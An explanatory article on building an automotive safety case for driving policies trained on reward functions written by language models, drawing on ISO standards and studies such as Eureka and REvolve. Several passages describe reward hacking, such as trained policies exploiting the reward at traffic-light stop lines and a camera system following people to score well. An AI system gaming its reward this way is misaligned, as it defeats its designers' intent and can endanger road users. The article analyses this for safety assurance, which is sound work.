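# Arguing the safety of a machine-written reward function in an automotive safety case

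## What a reward function is and what a safety case must show

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, a formula called the reward function scores what happened, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to raise later scores. Engineers use this method to train driving policies, the neural networks that choose when a vehicle steers, brakes or changes lane. People have usually written reward functions by hand, but language models can now write them as code.

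A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A carmaker that trains a policy on a machine-written reward function has to account for that function in the safety case. Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) largely define how to do this, and ISO designed the oldest for conventional software.

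### Reinforcement learning in brief

In an invented example, a motorway lane-change planner receives a description of the situation ten times a second. Engineers call this description the state, and here it consists of the car's own speed and lane and the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it. The planner then picks one of three actions: staying in lane, moving left or moving right. The policy links the state to the action. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a mapping from each state to a probability distribution over actions.

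After each action, the simulated traffic moves to a new state, and the reward function computes a single number from the old state, the action and the new state. In the invented planner, that number might be a small bonus for progress, minus a penalty for hard braking and a much larger penalty for a collision. Each component, with its weight, is called a reward term.

The policy's task is to collect as much reward as possible over a whole drive, and the total goes by the name of return. Most training methods discount it, so that a reward counts for less the further off it lies:

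G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. As *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) explains, the discount gives immediate rewards more weight than distant ones and keeps the total finite. It also shrinks the penalty for later collisions, which matters for safety. Suppose the invented planner uses γ = 0.99 and a collision penalty of 100. A collision ten seconds ahead is a hundred steps away, and 0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37, so the penalty counts for only about 37 in the present decision. At thirty seconds it counts for about 5.

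Traffic is unpredictable, and the policy may be partly random, so training aims at the average return over many drives (the expected return). Knox and colleagues point out that a reward function therefore ranks every possible policy from best to worst, and training searches for one near the top. If that ranking doesn't match the designers' view of good driving, a better training algorithm will not help. Because the ranking uses an average, a policy that gains a little on almost every drive but crashes on a rare one can rank above a more careful policy.

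*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a real reward function. It was used to train a policy whose copies drove all the vehicles in a simulator. The function has ten weighted terms and two further settings for the goal. In the "careful-driver" configuration, a collision subtracts 3 points plus a tenth of the speed, running a red light subtracts 1, and reaching the goal adds 1. Driving forward along the lane adds 0.00025 per step. Smaller terms cover comfort, lane position and reversing.

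Training of this kind often takes billions of steps, according to Rowe and colleagues. One billion steps of a tenth of a second add up to more than three years of driving, and an untrained policy crashes often, so training takes place in a simulator. Their simulator can process about 50,000 vehicle steps per second on a single graphics processor.

After training, the car needs the policy but does not need to score its own driving, so the reward function normally stays in the development environment. Rowe and colleagues separated the two further. They used the reward function to train a small "teacher" network that received exact positions from the simulator, then trained a larger network to imitate the teacher from camera images, without using any reward. The teacher takes the reward weights as an input, which lets a single network drive cautiously or aggressively, and they fixed that input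 at the careful-driver values for use. If a manufacturer shipped a policy of the teacher's type, it would also ship a few numbers from the reward function.

### What a safety case contains

In ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Systems and software assurance* (2025), the general standard on the subject, an assurance case consists of claims supported by argument and evidence. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. For the invented planner, one claim might be that the car does not begin a lane change into space that another vehicle is about to occupy. Results from ten thousand simulated lane changes would be evidence. The argument would connect these results to the claim, for instance by giving reasons to believe that the simulated traffic resembles traffic on the motorways where customers will drive.

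*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth element, context, since a claim that holds on a dry motorway may fail on a snowy one. It also argues that collecting documents is no longer enough for automated vehicles, because the safety case must show how each document contributes to the absence of unreasonable risk and whether the assumptions behind it will hold in the field.

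Engineers have disputed whether ISO 26262, the main automotive safety standard, requires an argument. A contributor to a mailing-list thread, *Safety Case Standards and Experience*, concluded from the wording of the first edition that a team without one does not conform. The clause on safety cases refers to progressively compiling the work products, which sounds like collecting documents, but the definitions are binding, and they describe a safety case as an argument that the safety requirements are complete and satisfied by evidence. This reading seems right, and it matters for reward functions because a file containing the reward code and its review minutes would prove very little by itself.

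Loba and colleagues also separate product arguments, which are based on features of the system itself, from process arguments, which are based on how people developed and assessed it. A test of the trained policy supports a product argument. Evidence about a reward function that never enters the car fits more naturally in a process argument, although it is also relevant to how the product behaves.

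The top claim of an automotive safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts", a phrase taken from ISO 26262. A safety case therefore does not have to show zero risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a relative notion of safety and also finds it in European type-approval rules, which treat risk as unreasonable when it exceeds that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle.

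Nolte and colleagues explain that developers cannot just choose the most cautious design, because a vehicle that avoids every risk does not provide the mobility that people bought it for. Developers must balance risk against mobility. A reward function also sets this balance, through the ratio between its bonus for progress and its penalty for a crash, whether or not anybody chose that ratio with acceptable risk in mind.

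### The three standards

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. A typical example is a memory fault that makes the invented planner swerve. Part 3 of the standard begins at the level of the whole vehicle, with a definition of the item under development, followed by hazard analysis and risk assessment (ISO, 2018).

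In that assessment, engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity is how badly people could be hurt, exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event could do harm, and controllability is how well the driver or others could still avert that harm. The three ratings determine the event's Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. An event gets ASIL D only if it has the worst rating on all three scales, and the mildest combinations get no ASIL. An unintended swerve at motorway speed would rate towards the upper end, because the injuries could be fatal, motorway driving is common, and a driver would have a fraction of a second to react.

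The engineers then write a safety goal, a top-level requirement that counters the hazard and carries its ASIL. For the swerve, it might be "The vehicle shall not leave its lane without a valid lane-change decision." In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) describe how the team refines the goal into functional requirements, then technical requirements, then hardware and software requirements, passing the ASIL down at each stage. A higher ASIL calls for more rigour. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods for software in the edition then in force, from coding guidelines to test-coverage measures, and how strongly each is recommended depends on the ASIL.

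The 2018 edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* is still the published one, but ISO is revising it. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as confidence in software tools. It opened the ballot on Part 10, the guideline, on the same day.

ISO 26262 does not cover how well a function performs when nothing is broken. It assumes that the intended functionality is safe, as ISO 21448 points out. ISO 21448 covers the remaining risk under the name safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. Suppose that every sensor and processor in the invented planner works as built, and the car still pulls out in front of a motorcycle approaching at twice the car's speed. The function has what ISO 21448 calls a functional insufficiency, which can be an inadequate specification or a limit on technical performance. The fast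 motorcycle is the triggering condition, the circumstance on the road that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. ISO's own example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on the highway.

Under ISO 21448, engineers sort driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers address known hazardous scenarios with design changes and targeted tests. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder because nobody can write a test for a situation nobody has thought of, so teams look for them with long-distance driving and broad simulation. The teams aim to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. The motorcycle scenario becomes known when an engineer thinks of it or a test vehicle encounters it.

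In ISO 21448, "driving policy" means the strategy and rules that define acceptable actions for the vehicle, whereas in reinforcement learning "policy" means the trained network, which may or may not follow such rules.

The newest of the three is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800 (PAS means Publicly Available Specification). It applies to AI elements in on-board vehicle systems, adapting ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 to cover its functional insufficiencies. ISO acknowledges in the introduction that AI applications are too varied, and the technology too fast-moving, for detailed requirements on process or product, so the document mainly helps each project build its own assurance argument. A team cannot use it alone, because it leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level work under the other standards. Its primary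 focus is machine learning, but it does not go into the details of particular methods.

### Where a reward function fits badly

ISO 26262 assumes that engineers start with a hazard, write a safety goal, refine it in steps into requirements, and then write code that meets the last requirement. At each step, a reviewer can compare the result with the step before. Salay and Czarnecki stress that the standard depends on complete specification of a component's safety requirements, because otherwise the safety case cannot trace the code's behaviour back to the hazards.

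They also estimated how many verification and testing methods no longer apply when machine learning breaks this chain, weighting each method by how strongly ISO 26262 recommends it. Without a specification, about half no longer apply, even if engineers can read the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97 per cent of testing methods still apply, but roughly three quarters of verification methods do not. These figures come from an analysis of supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and they predate the current edition of the standard. The reasoning partly applies to reinforcement learning.

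Salay and Czarnecki object that a set of training examples cannot replace a specification, because it covers only the cases it happens to contain. A reward function does better in this respect, because it is readable code that gives a score for any situation the simulator can produce. But it does not state what the vehicle shall do. It assigns scores to outcomes, and training then finds behaviour that scores well. In the careful-driver setting of Rowe and colleagues, the penalty for a very slow collision equals the bonus for three completed trips. No requirement in a safety case has that form, since under "shall not collide" no number of completed trips offsets a collision.

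The reward weights alone do not determine the behaviour. The same careful-driver setting gives the speeding penalty a weight of zero, but the simulator caps each vehicle's speed. The simulator also halts any car that crashes, so a collision ends the car's trip as well as incurring the penalty. Someone who reviewed only the reward function would misjudge both points. Training can also produce unintended behaviour that scores well. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that policies trained on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines.

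Refining a safety goal for the invented planner might produce the requirement that the car shall not move into a gap of less than two seconds. In conventional software, a programmer writes a condition that blocks the manoeuvre, and a reviewer can find the line, read it and test it. In the reinforcement-learning version, the requirement becomes a penalty of, say, 5 points for entering a shorter gap. The reviewer can find and read that line too, but it is in the reward function, and the car carries only the network. Whether the car will enter a gap of a second and a half depends on the other reward weights, the discount factor, the traffic in the simulator and how long the training ran, so the engineers have to run the policy to find out.

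## How a language model writes a driving reward

Engineers usually design a reward function by trial and error. They write a formula, train a policy, watch it drive, change a weight and train again. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported working this way, and 89 per cent said their final rewards were sub-optimal.

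A language model can take over writing the reward function and much of the adjusting. It drafts several reward functions, a training program tries them out, and the results go into the next prompt. The model, its prompts and this search loop make up the generator.

### The loop

Ma and colleagues built Eureka for simulated robots, and later generators largely follow its design. The first prompt contains the simulator's source code and a short description of the task. A script trims the code to the parts that define the state and the actions. For the invented lane-change planner, the description might be "drive along the motorway quickly and safely, changing lanes where useful", and the code would list variables such as the car's speed, its lane and the distance to the vehicle ahead. This list limits what the reward can contain. If the simulator has no variable for a wet road, the model can't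 write a term that favours slower driving in the rain.

The prompt also includes general instructions that methods of this kind share. *RF-Agent* (2026), a recent successor, reproduces them, and *MLREF* (2026) uses nearly the same words. The instructions give the model the role of "reward engineer", call for a function that helps the agent learn the task as effectively as possible, and set technical rules about data types. They don't mention safety, so in a driving project it has to come in through the task description, the scoring of the results or human feedback.

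The model writes a Python function that returns the total reward and, separately, the value of each reward term. Eureka requests 16 such functions at a time because some will not run. At least one of the first 16 ran in every environment that Ma and colleagues tried.

Next, a training program trains a separate policy on each working candidate. A fitness function scores each finished policy on the whole task rather than on each step. In Eureka, a person supplies the fitness function. For the invented planner, it might be the share of drives that reach the end of the route on time without a collision.

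The model can't tell from the score alone what to change, so Eureka also reports how the value of each reward term changed during training. If the penalty for hard braking stayed the same throughout, the policy never learned to reduce it, and the model might give that term more weight. When Ma and colleagues left this information out, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. Eureka puts the best candidate's code and the report back into the prompt, and the model writes 16 variations of the code, which may change a constant, replace one mathematical form with another or add a term.

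Eureka runs this cycle five times in each search and carries out five separate searches, which produces 400 candidates for each task. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. The human rewards came from the researchers who had designed the tasks, so the comparison was fair. But success is easy to measure in these tasks, which include opening a door and turning an object in a robot hand.

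An engineer can also start the search from a hand-written reward. On the tasks where Ma and colleagues tried this, the resulting reward did better than both the hand-written one and the one Eureka wrote without it. They suggest that people are good at knowing which variables matter but less good at turning them into a formula. A safety team could start from terms it has already analysed, although the model can still rewrite them.

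### Scoring without a fitness function

Driving well is harder to measure than opening a door. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) argues that anyone who could write a good fitness function for driving could probably write a good reward function too, so it has people watch the policies drive instead.

In REvolve, GPT-4 Turbo writes 16 reward functions per generation, and each one trains a policy in the driving simulator AirSim. Ten volunteers then each compare 20 pairs of video clips, which last 30 to 40 seconds. They choose the better driver in each pair and tick boxes for what they liked or would improve. The Elo system converts their choices into ratings, and the ticked boxes become text for the next prompt.

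REvolve also searches differently from Eureka, which builds only on the best candidate of each round and can get stuck as a result. REvolve spreads its candidates over 13 groups and keeps any new candidate that scores at least its group's average. Half the time, the model creates a candidate by altering one term of an existing function, and otherwise it combines the best terms of two. Seven generations produced 112 policies. Each generation took about 50 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, so the whole search took roughly two weeks. Because the search needs so much computing time, Hazra and colleagues report only two random seeds.

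A new panel then rated the best policies. A human driver received an Elo rating of 1586, REvolve 1575, Eureka with human feedback 1499 and a reward designed by experts 1397. These ratings imply that the panel would prefer the human to REvolve only about 52 per cent of the time, and REvolve to the expert design about 74 per cent of the time. The ratings measure how the driving looks in half-minute clips, which would hardly ever show a rare crash.

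Hazra and colleagues also trained new policies with the same rewards in harder traffic, with several other cars manoeuvring. On average, the REvolve policy lasted 135 of 1,000 steps before a collision or a speeding violation ended the drive. The Eureka policy lasted 99 steps and the expert design 71, while the human driver completed all 1,000. They suspect that the policy's vision network sometimes missed oncoming cars, which changing the reward would not fix.

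In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) retrained policies on REvolve's best reward code in the simulator CARLA, among cars, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles. Late in training, 77 per cent of episodes included a collision. The figure was 93 per cent for a reward from REvolve's automatic version, which uses a fitness function instead of volunteers, and 19 per cent for Huang and colleagues' own method. They conclude that reward code from a language model cannot reliably encode safe driving in mixed traffic. Their results don't quite support this, because the automatic version had the fewest collisions per kilometre of all the methods (0.81, against 1.61 for their own). The REvolve code also came from a search in a different simulator with different traffic.

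In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) sought policies for the racing game Gran Turismo 7. To reduce the need for volunteers, they gave most of the judging to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. They described the task only as "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The prompt contained a commented list of the game's variables, which the team had tidied up beforehand, instead of source code.

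Their generator first describes each reward term in plain English and then writes the code and the weights. This gives a reviewer a statement of intent to compare with the code. Each round produces ten candidates, and any that fail on randomly chosen states go back to the model with the error message. A filter then keeps the five candidates that agree best with judgements from earlier rounds. It calculates

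σ = (2P − D) / D

where D is the number of earlier judgements and P the number with which the candidate agrees. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The five survivors each train a policy, the vision-language model compares all ten pairs, and one of the researchers watches the winner and writes comments for the next round. There are four rounds.

The filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 judgements to predict well and a run collected at most 40. The vision-language model did better. It agreed with human experts 74 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent agreement among the experts themselves. Its agreement dropped to 63 per cent when it had only video, without data on positions and speeds.

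The team ran the procedure ten times and compared the results with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing policy whose reward experts had refined by hand. They called a policy valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy policies. All ten runs gave valid policies, and three finished races in better positions than GT Sophy. Without the researcher's comments, which came to a few paragraphs per run, only three of the ten were valid.

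Ma, Subramanian and colleagues also examined 200 of the generated functions. Every one had terms for collisions, leaving the track and forward progress, and 91 per cent had a term for smooth driving. The functions differed mostly in their weights. After the researchers tuned the weights, nearly all the functions correlated almost perfectly with the best one. However, when they retrained two poor candidates with tuned weights, one gained places but had more collisions. Checking that a reward function contains the expected terms therefore gives little evidence of how safely the policy will drive.

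Similarity to a human-designed reward is no better a guide to performance. In the Gran Turismo work, similarity had almost no relation to racing performance, and some of Eureka's rewards did much better than the human ones despite correlating negatively with them.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a generator that works without a human judge. A language model receives a plain-language description of the system and its goal, then writes both the reward functions and the measures for choosing between them. Three separately written evaluation programs vote on the best of eight candidates, and the loop runs for five rounds.

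LEARN-Opt and Eureka were both run ten times on each of five simulated control tasks, none of which involved driving. Every final reward was then retrained with new random seeds and compared with the simulator's original reward. For both generators, the average final reward did worse than the original on all five tasks, but the best of the ten runs often did better. On a task where a four-legged robot runs forward, the original reward produced an average speed of 7.04, compared with 5.30 for LEARN-Opt's average reward and 8.07 for its best.

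Most of these runs used a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. Six other configurations, including larger models, showed a similar pattern, with averages almost always below the original. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the size of the shortfall may have changed. Still, a single run of a generator is weak evidence that its reward is good, and a team that reports only its best run should say how many others it discarded.

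*RF-Agent* and *MLREF* still produce code, but they search for it differently. *RF-Agent* uses a branching tree of candidates, and *MLREF* reuses parts of earlier functions. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the complexity of much generated code to treating a task as a single whole, so it divides the task into short stages.

### Code compared with model-scored rewards

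All of these generators produce code that a reviewer can read, but the names of the terms may mislead. One function that Ma, Liang and colleagues print as an example has a term called "angular_velocity_penalty", which appears to discourage a robot hand from spinning an object too fast. However, the term subtracts about 0.2 from the reward just above the threshold of 0.5 and only about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so it barely penalizes fast spinning. A reviewer can discover this by calculating the term's value at different speeds.

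In other methods, a model scores the steps of the simulated drive directly, so there is no such line to check. Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, tried this with two small language models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, on a simulated motorway. After each action, the model received the car's speed and the time to collision in its current lane, with values from before and after the action. The prompt specified a score from 0 to 10, with priority for avoiding collisions, keeping to about 30 metres per second if safe, and driving smoothly.

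In one version, the total reward was half this score and half a conventional reward for speed and collisions. After 50,000 training steps, the policy trained with Qwen finished 57 per cent of its motorway drives without a collision. The policy trained with Gemma finished 99 per cent, though it drove much more slowly. The conventional reward alone gave 89 per cent. Anvar and colleagues used the same prompt and training method for both models, and the Gemma policy was safer in all six combinations of road type and training length, so a lucky training run is unlikely to explain the difference. A reviewer who approved the prompt would not have known which policy to expect.

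DriveVLM-RL works with images. A model called CLIP measures how well a picture matches a sentence, and the basic score is

R = ½ × match with "the road is clear with no car accidents" − ½ × match with "two cars have collided with each other on the road"

If the camera image contains a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or animal, a larger model generates a description of the danger from the last few frames, for example that a pedestrian is crossing ahead. CLIP then also compares the image with that description. The combined score sets a target speed, and ordinary formulas for speed, lane position, heading and stability complete the reward. Huang and colleagues discard all these models after training.

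Images are useful because a pedestrian standing on the pavement and one stepping into the road may be equally far away, so a formula based on distance treats them alike. Image-based rewards can also improve driving. *DriveReward* (2026) presents a vision-language model trained specifically to score driving. Using it as the reward raised a policy's driving score in a simulated benchmark from 40.2 to 51.4.

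A safety case is harder to argue because nobody can look up how much a short gap lowers the reward. An engineer can read the prompt and the formulas that use the model's score, but has to run the model to learn the score for any particular scene. The project therefore has to keep the exact version of the model it used, since another version may score the same scene differently.

*DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) combines both approaches. Part of its reward is a readable product of four factors, for speed, lane position, heading and stability, so that part is zero if any factor is zero. It adds a CLIP-style comparison with descriptions of the present danger and the ideal outcome. A second model writes new descriptions when the scene changes enough, and that model continues to learn while the policy trains. The same scene can therefore receive different rewards early and late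 in training, and there may be no single fixed function for a reviewer to examine.

### Use in production cars

All the driving results above come from simulators or a game, and none of the studies reports a production vehicle whose policy learned from a model-written reward. Hazra and colleagues call real-world use a key open question for REvolve. Wasif and colleagues computed DriveMind's image-based score on 10,000 real dash-cam pictures, but the policy did not drive a real car.

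They also do not show how carmakers train the policies they sell. Huang and colleagues describe version 14 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in late 2025, as an advance in end-to-end neural driving. That phrase describes the software's structure, and developers can train such a network by imitating human drivers, by reinforcement learning or by both. An assessor would need the manufacturer's development records to establish whether training used a reward function and whether a language model wrote it.

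### The invented planner's reward function

Suppose that a generator has now produced a reward function for the invented lane-change planner. To keep the arithmetic simple, the planner from here on makes one decision a second instead of ten. A training drive lasts 60 steps, and there is no discounting, so the return is the plain sum of the rewards. At each step, the reward is

r = min(v, 30)/30 + 0.2L − 0.5G − 0.1|j| − 50C

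The invented function has five terms:

- **Speed, min(v, 30)/30.** The car's speed v is in metres per second. The term rises from 0 at a standstill to 1 at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and then stays at 1, so going faster earns nothing more. The planner affects speed through its choice of lane, because the car has to slow down behind slower traffic.
- **Lane change, 0.2L.** L is 1 on a step when the car completes a lane change and 0 otherwise. This bonus encourages the policy to try lane changes early in training, when it has not yet learned that they can save time.
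- **Short gap, 0.5G.** G is 1 if the car would reach the present position of the vehicle ahead in less than a second, and 0 otherwise. At 30 m/s, that means a gap of less than 30 metres. The car pays the penalty for every second that the gap stays this short.
- **Jerk, 0.1|j|.** Longitudinal jerk, j, is the rate at which forward acceleration changes, in m/s³, and passengers feel it as a jolt. If the car goes from a steady speed to braking at 2 m/s² within one second, the jerk is 2 in size and the penalty is 0.2.
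- **Collision, 50C.** C is 1 if the car collides and 0 otherwise. A collision also ends the episode, so the car earns nothing for the remaining steps.

A car that follows a lorry at 25 m/s for the full minute, with a safe gap, earns 50. If it moves out after 20 seconds and drives at 30 m/s for the remaining 40, it earns about 57, ignoring the small penalty for accelerating. A car that drives at 30 m/s and crashes on the thirtieth step earns 30 for speed and loses 50 for the crash, for a total of −20. A hazard analysis of the function's terms will find several flaws, though the function looks sensible at first reading.

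The loop leaves many records besides the final formula:

- the task description, the general instructions and the simulator's list of variables, in every version that went into a prompt;
- the name and version of the language model, with its settings for randomness;
- all the candidate functions, including those that crashed or lost (80 in a single search of Eureka's size);
- any plain-language descriptions of the terms;
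- the training logs, with the value of each term over time, the random seeds and the simulator version;
- the trained policies, their scores and any video clips;
- the judgements and written comments of people or models, and the reasons for the final choice.

A project should choose which of these to keep based on what it must later trace, but it can't count on recreating them by running the loop again. Nvidia had retired the simulator used in the original Eureka experiments, so Cardenoso and Caarls had to compare LEARN-Opt with a version of Eureka for the simulator's successor.

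## Classifying the reward function and the model that wrote it

The team developing the hypothetical lane-change planner now has a five-term reward function, the records of the search that produced it, and a trained policy. Before planning any reviews, the team must decide whether to classify the reward function as a requirement, a design, software or a dataset, because ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 call for different documents and checks for each. The team must also rate the model that generated the reward function separately, as a development tool.

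### Five possible classes

ISO's published contents list for ISO/PAS 8800 has no heading for reward functions or reinforcement learning, so a team has to argue for a classification by analogy. Five classes are plausible.

| Class | Work products | Checks | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety requirement | Requirement with an ASIL and a link to its safety goal | Completeness, consistency, traceability; tests that the policy complies | Poor |
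| Design specification | Description of the terms, with reasons for each form and weight | Review against the safety requirements; safety analysis | Good |
| Software unit | Unit design, code, test report | Coding rules, static analysis, unit tests | Partial |
| Counterpart of training data | Data requirements and a report justifying them | Dataset safety analysis, verification, validation | Partial |
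| Development-log entry | Version, reasons, training results | Completeness of the log | Necessary, but not enough |

Mickle and Nelson's webinar for requirements engineers, *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, describes how a team following clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800 traces each AI safety requirement to a source, such as a vehicle-level requirement or a cause found in a safety analysis. The team also gives evidence that the requirement deals with that source. Two of the planner's five reward terms have no such source. The speed term is there because customers want to reach their destinations, and the lane-change bonus is there to help the policy early in training. If the team classified the whole reward function as a safety requirement, it would be treating both terms as necessary for the car to be safe.

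As a design specification, the function describes how the team intends to obtain the required behaviour, and a reviewer can ask whether that design is likely to work. Mickle and Nelson list "justified design decisions" among the safety-related properties in an annex of ISO/PAS 8800. For the planner, somebody would have to explain why the collision weight is 50 and not 500. A language model will produce an explanation on request, but that may not be how it chose the number, so an engineer has to judge whether the explanation holds.

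The function is also code, so a team could apply the ISO 26262 rules for a software unit. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) reproduces many of them, such as initialising every variable and avoiding implicit type conversions. Another rule, strongly recommended from ASIL B upwards, is to avoid creating objects while the program runs, but almost every line of a Python function creates them. Creating objects this way can exhaust a small controller's memory during a drive, whereas on a training server the worst result is usually a failed run.

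These rules also don't address the larger problem, which is that a reward function can run perfectly and still give a high score to reckless overtaking. According to Salay and Czarnecki, the principle behind the rules is to reduce the risk from software failure through adequate rigour in development, and such a reward function has not failed as software. Unit tests are still worth having because they would expose a term like the spinning penalty in Eureka's example, which almost vanished at the speeds it should have discouraged most.

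The comparison with training data is less obvious. Labelled examples give a network both situations and right answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the simulator supplies the situations and the reward function supplies the judgement. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt a University of York assurance method for supervised learning and call the result AMLAS-RL. They keep the original method's four properties of good data (relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness) and apply them mainly to the simulator. They also note that the reward function affects these properties because it influences which states the policy explores. The planner's lane-change bonus, for example, would lead the policy to practise many more lane changes, so removing it would change the training experience even if the simulator stayed the same.

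Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 defines a dataset life cycle that runs from safety analysis and requirements through design and verification to maintenance. Much of this doesn't apply to a reward function, which is a formula and contains no samples to count or relabel. However, a team can record which situations the policy encountered under each version of the reward function and check that record for gaps.

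AMLAS-RL includes the reward function in the model development log, along with the network's architecture and the software libraries. Imrie and colleagues call its inclusion "paramount". If the policy later exploits the reward, the log helps the team work out why, and the team may discover that its safety requirements were too vague for anyone to write a suitable reward. AMLAS-RL is a research proposal, not a standard, but it is one of the few methods that give the reward function a definite place. Someone still has to examine the function, because the log only preserves it.

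### The case for assuring only the policy

On one view, the reward function is a training aid that the car does not contain, so the team should focus on testing the policy and give the reward ordinary quality management. ISO 26262 labels this QM, and *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that an element with that label needs no safety management. The standard's rules on ASILs also seem to support this view, because requirements inherit their ASILs from safety goals, and a reward function that carries no safety requirement has no ASIL to inherit.

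The scope of ISO/PAS 8800, which covers only AI on board the vehicle, supports the same conclusion. ISO intends its guidance for cases where a team can foresee allocating safety requirements to AI, either because AI performs the function or because it acts as a safety mechanism. ISO equates these uses with levels A1, A2 and C of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety in all industries. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition of that report, defines six usage levels. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

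| Level | Role of the AI | Example around the lane-change planner |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety-relevant system, where it can make automated decisions | The policy |
| A2 | Works in the safety-relevant system without making automated decisions | A network that diagnoses a dirty camera |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | The generator |
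| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that cannot make automated decisions | A language model that drafts code for a fault display |
| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect it indirectly | A network whose choice of following distance changes how often emergency braking is needed |
| D | Has no effect on the safety function, because the design separates the two | A voice assistant on an isolated processor |

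The generator is therefore at level B1, outside the levels that ISO matches to ISO/PAS 8800. The planner's reward function has no level, because it is ordinary code once the language model has written it. If a vision-language model scored the drives directly, as in DriveVLM-RL, it would also be at B1, because it would be AI used in development.

The generator still needs scrutiny. TR 5469 combines the usage level with a technology class. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods beyond them, which engineers can identify. No suitable set of methods is known for Class III. According to the report, deep-learning models are likely to fall mostly into Class II or III, and Class II still requires an "appropriate set of requirements" at level B1. A team that uses a language model will want to argue for Class II, and its best argument is probably that the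 team can check everything the model writes.

Testing only the policy has a practical weakness too. The report lists limited test coverage among the problems of verifying AI, and a tester who has read the reward function knows better where to look. For example, the planner's short-gap penalty stops applying once the gap reaches one second. A tester who knows this will check how the car behaves at 1.1 seconds when the vehicle ahead brakes hard, a test that someone who has seen only the policy might not think to run. Imrie and colleagues also recommend test scenarios that can reveal reward hacking, which are easier to write with access to the reward function.

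### The case for treating the reward as the specification

The opposite view is that the reward function is in effect the specification, because nothing else defines good driving for the training algorithm, and so every term needs the rigour of a safety requirement. This view has some merit. Imrie and colleagues expect a reward function to incorporate all aspects of the desired behaviour, and they treat the attempt to encode a safety requirement in it as an early test of that requirement. If the engineers can't express "do not force the following driver to brake hard" in the simulator's variables, they have found an important problem before training starts.

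A specification has to let someone say that a system is wrong, and a reward function can't do this when the policy has exploited a flaw in it. TR 5469 describes reward hacking as finding a solution that is better mathematically but dangerous if it violates real-world assumptions. Its example is a camera system that is rewarded for detecting people, so it follows the same people around and misses critical events elsewhere. That system performs very well if it is judged only by its reward. TR 5469 suggests adding either an independent system that verifies the reward claims or a separate reward function based only on the desired outcome, both of which provide a second standard for judging the system.

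AMLAS-RL also separates the safety requirements from the reward. The team settles the requirements in the first two stages and designs the reward in the fourth. In the wheeled-robot demonstration, the requirements are limits on collisions and exposure, while the reward is a running score. The verification team then tests against the requirements.

The rigour expected of requirements should therefore apply to a separate set of requirements on the policy's behaviour. Clause 9.5 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers refining such requirements, but its heading limits it to supervised machine learning. Mickle and Nelson show how refinement works for a network that detects pedestrians. The team starts with a limit on how often the network may miss a nearby pedestrian twice in a row. There may be too many possible inputs to compute the probability of an error, so the team refines the limit into a measurable performance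 target and a requirement for sufficient diversity, for instance in the types of pedestrian.

Whether a camera image contains a pedestrian has a right answer, but a single decision to stay in lane usually doesn't, because its quality depends on what happens over the next several seconds. Imrie and colleagues likewise recommend analysing sequences of steps instead of individual decisions. A team can still borrow the form of clause 9.5. For the invented planner, a quantitative requirement might be that no more than one lane change in 10,000 makes the following vehicle brake harder than 3 m/s². A qualitative requirement might be that the test traffic includes motorcycles, lorries and drivers who speed up to close a gap.

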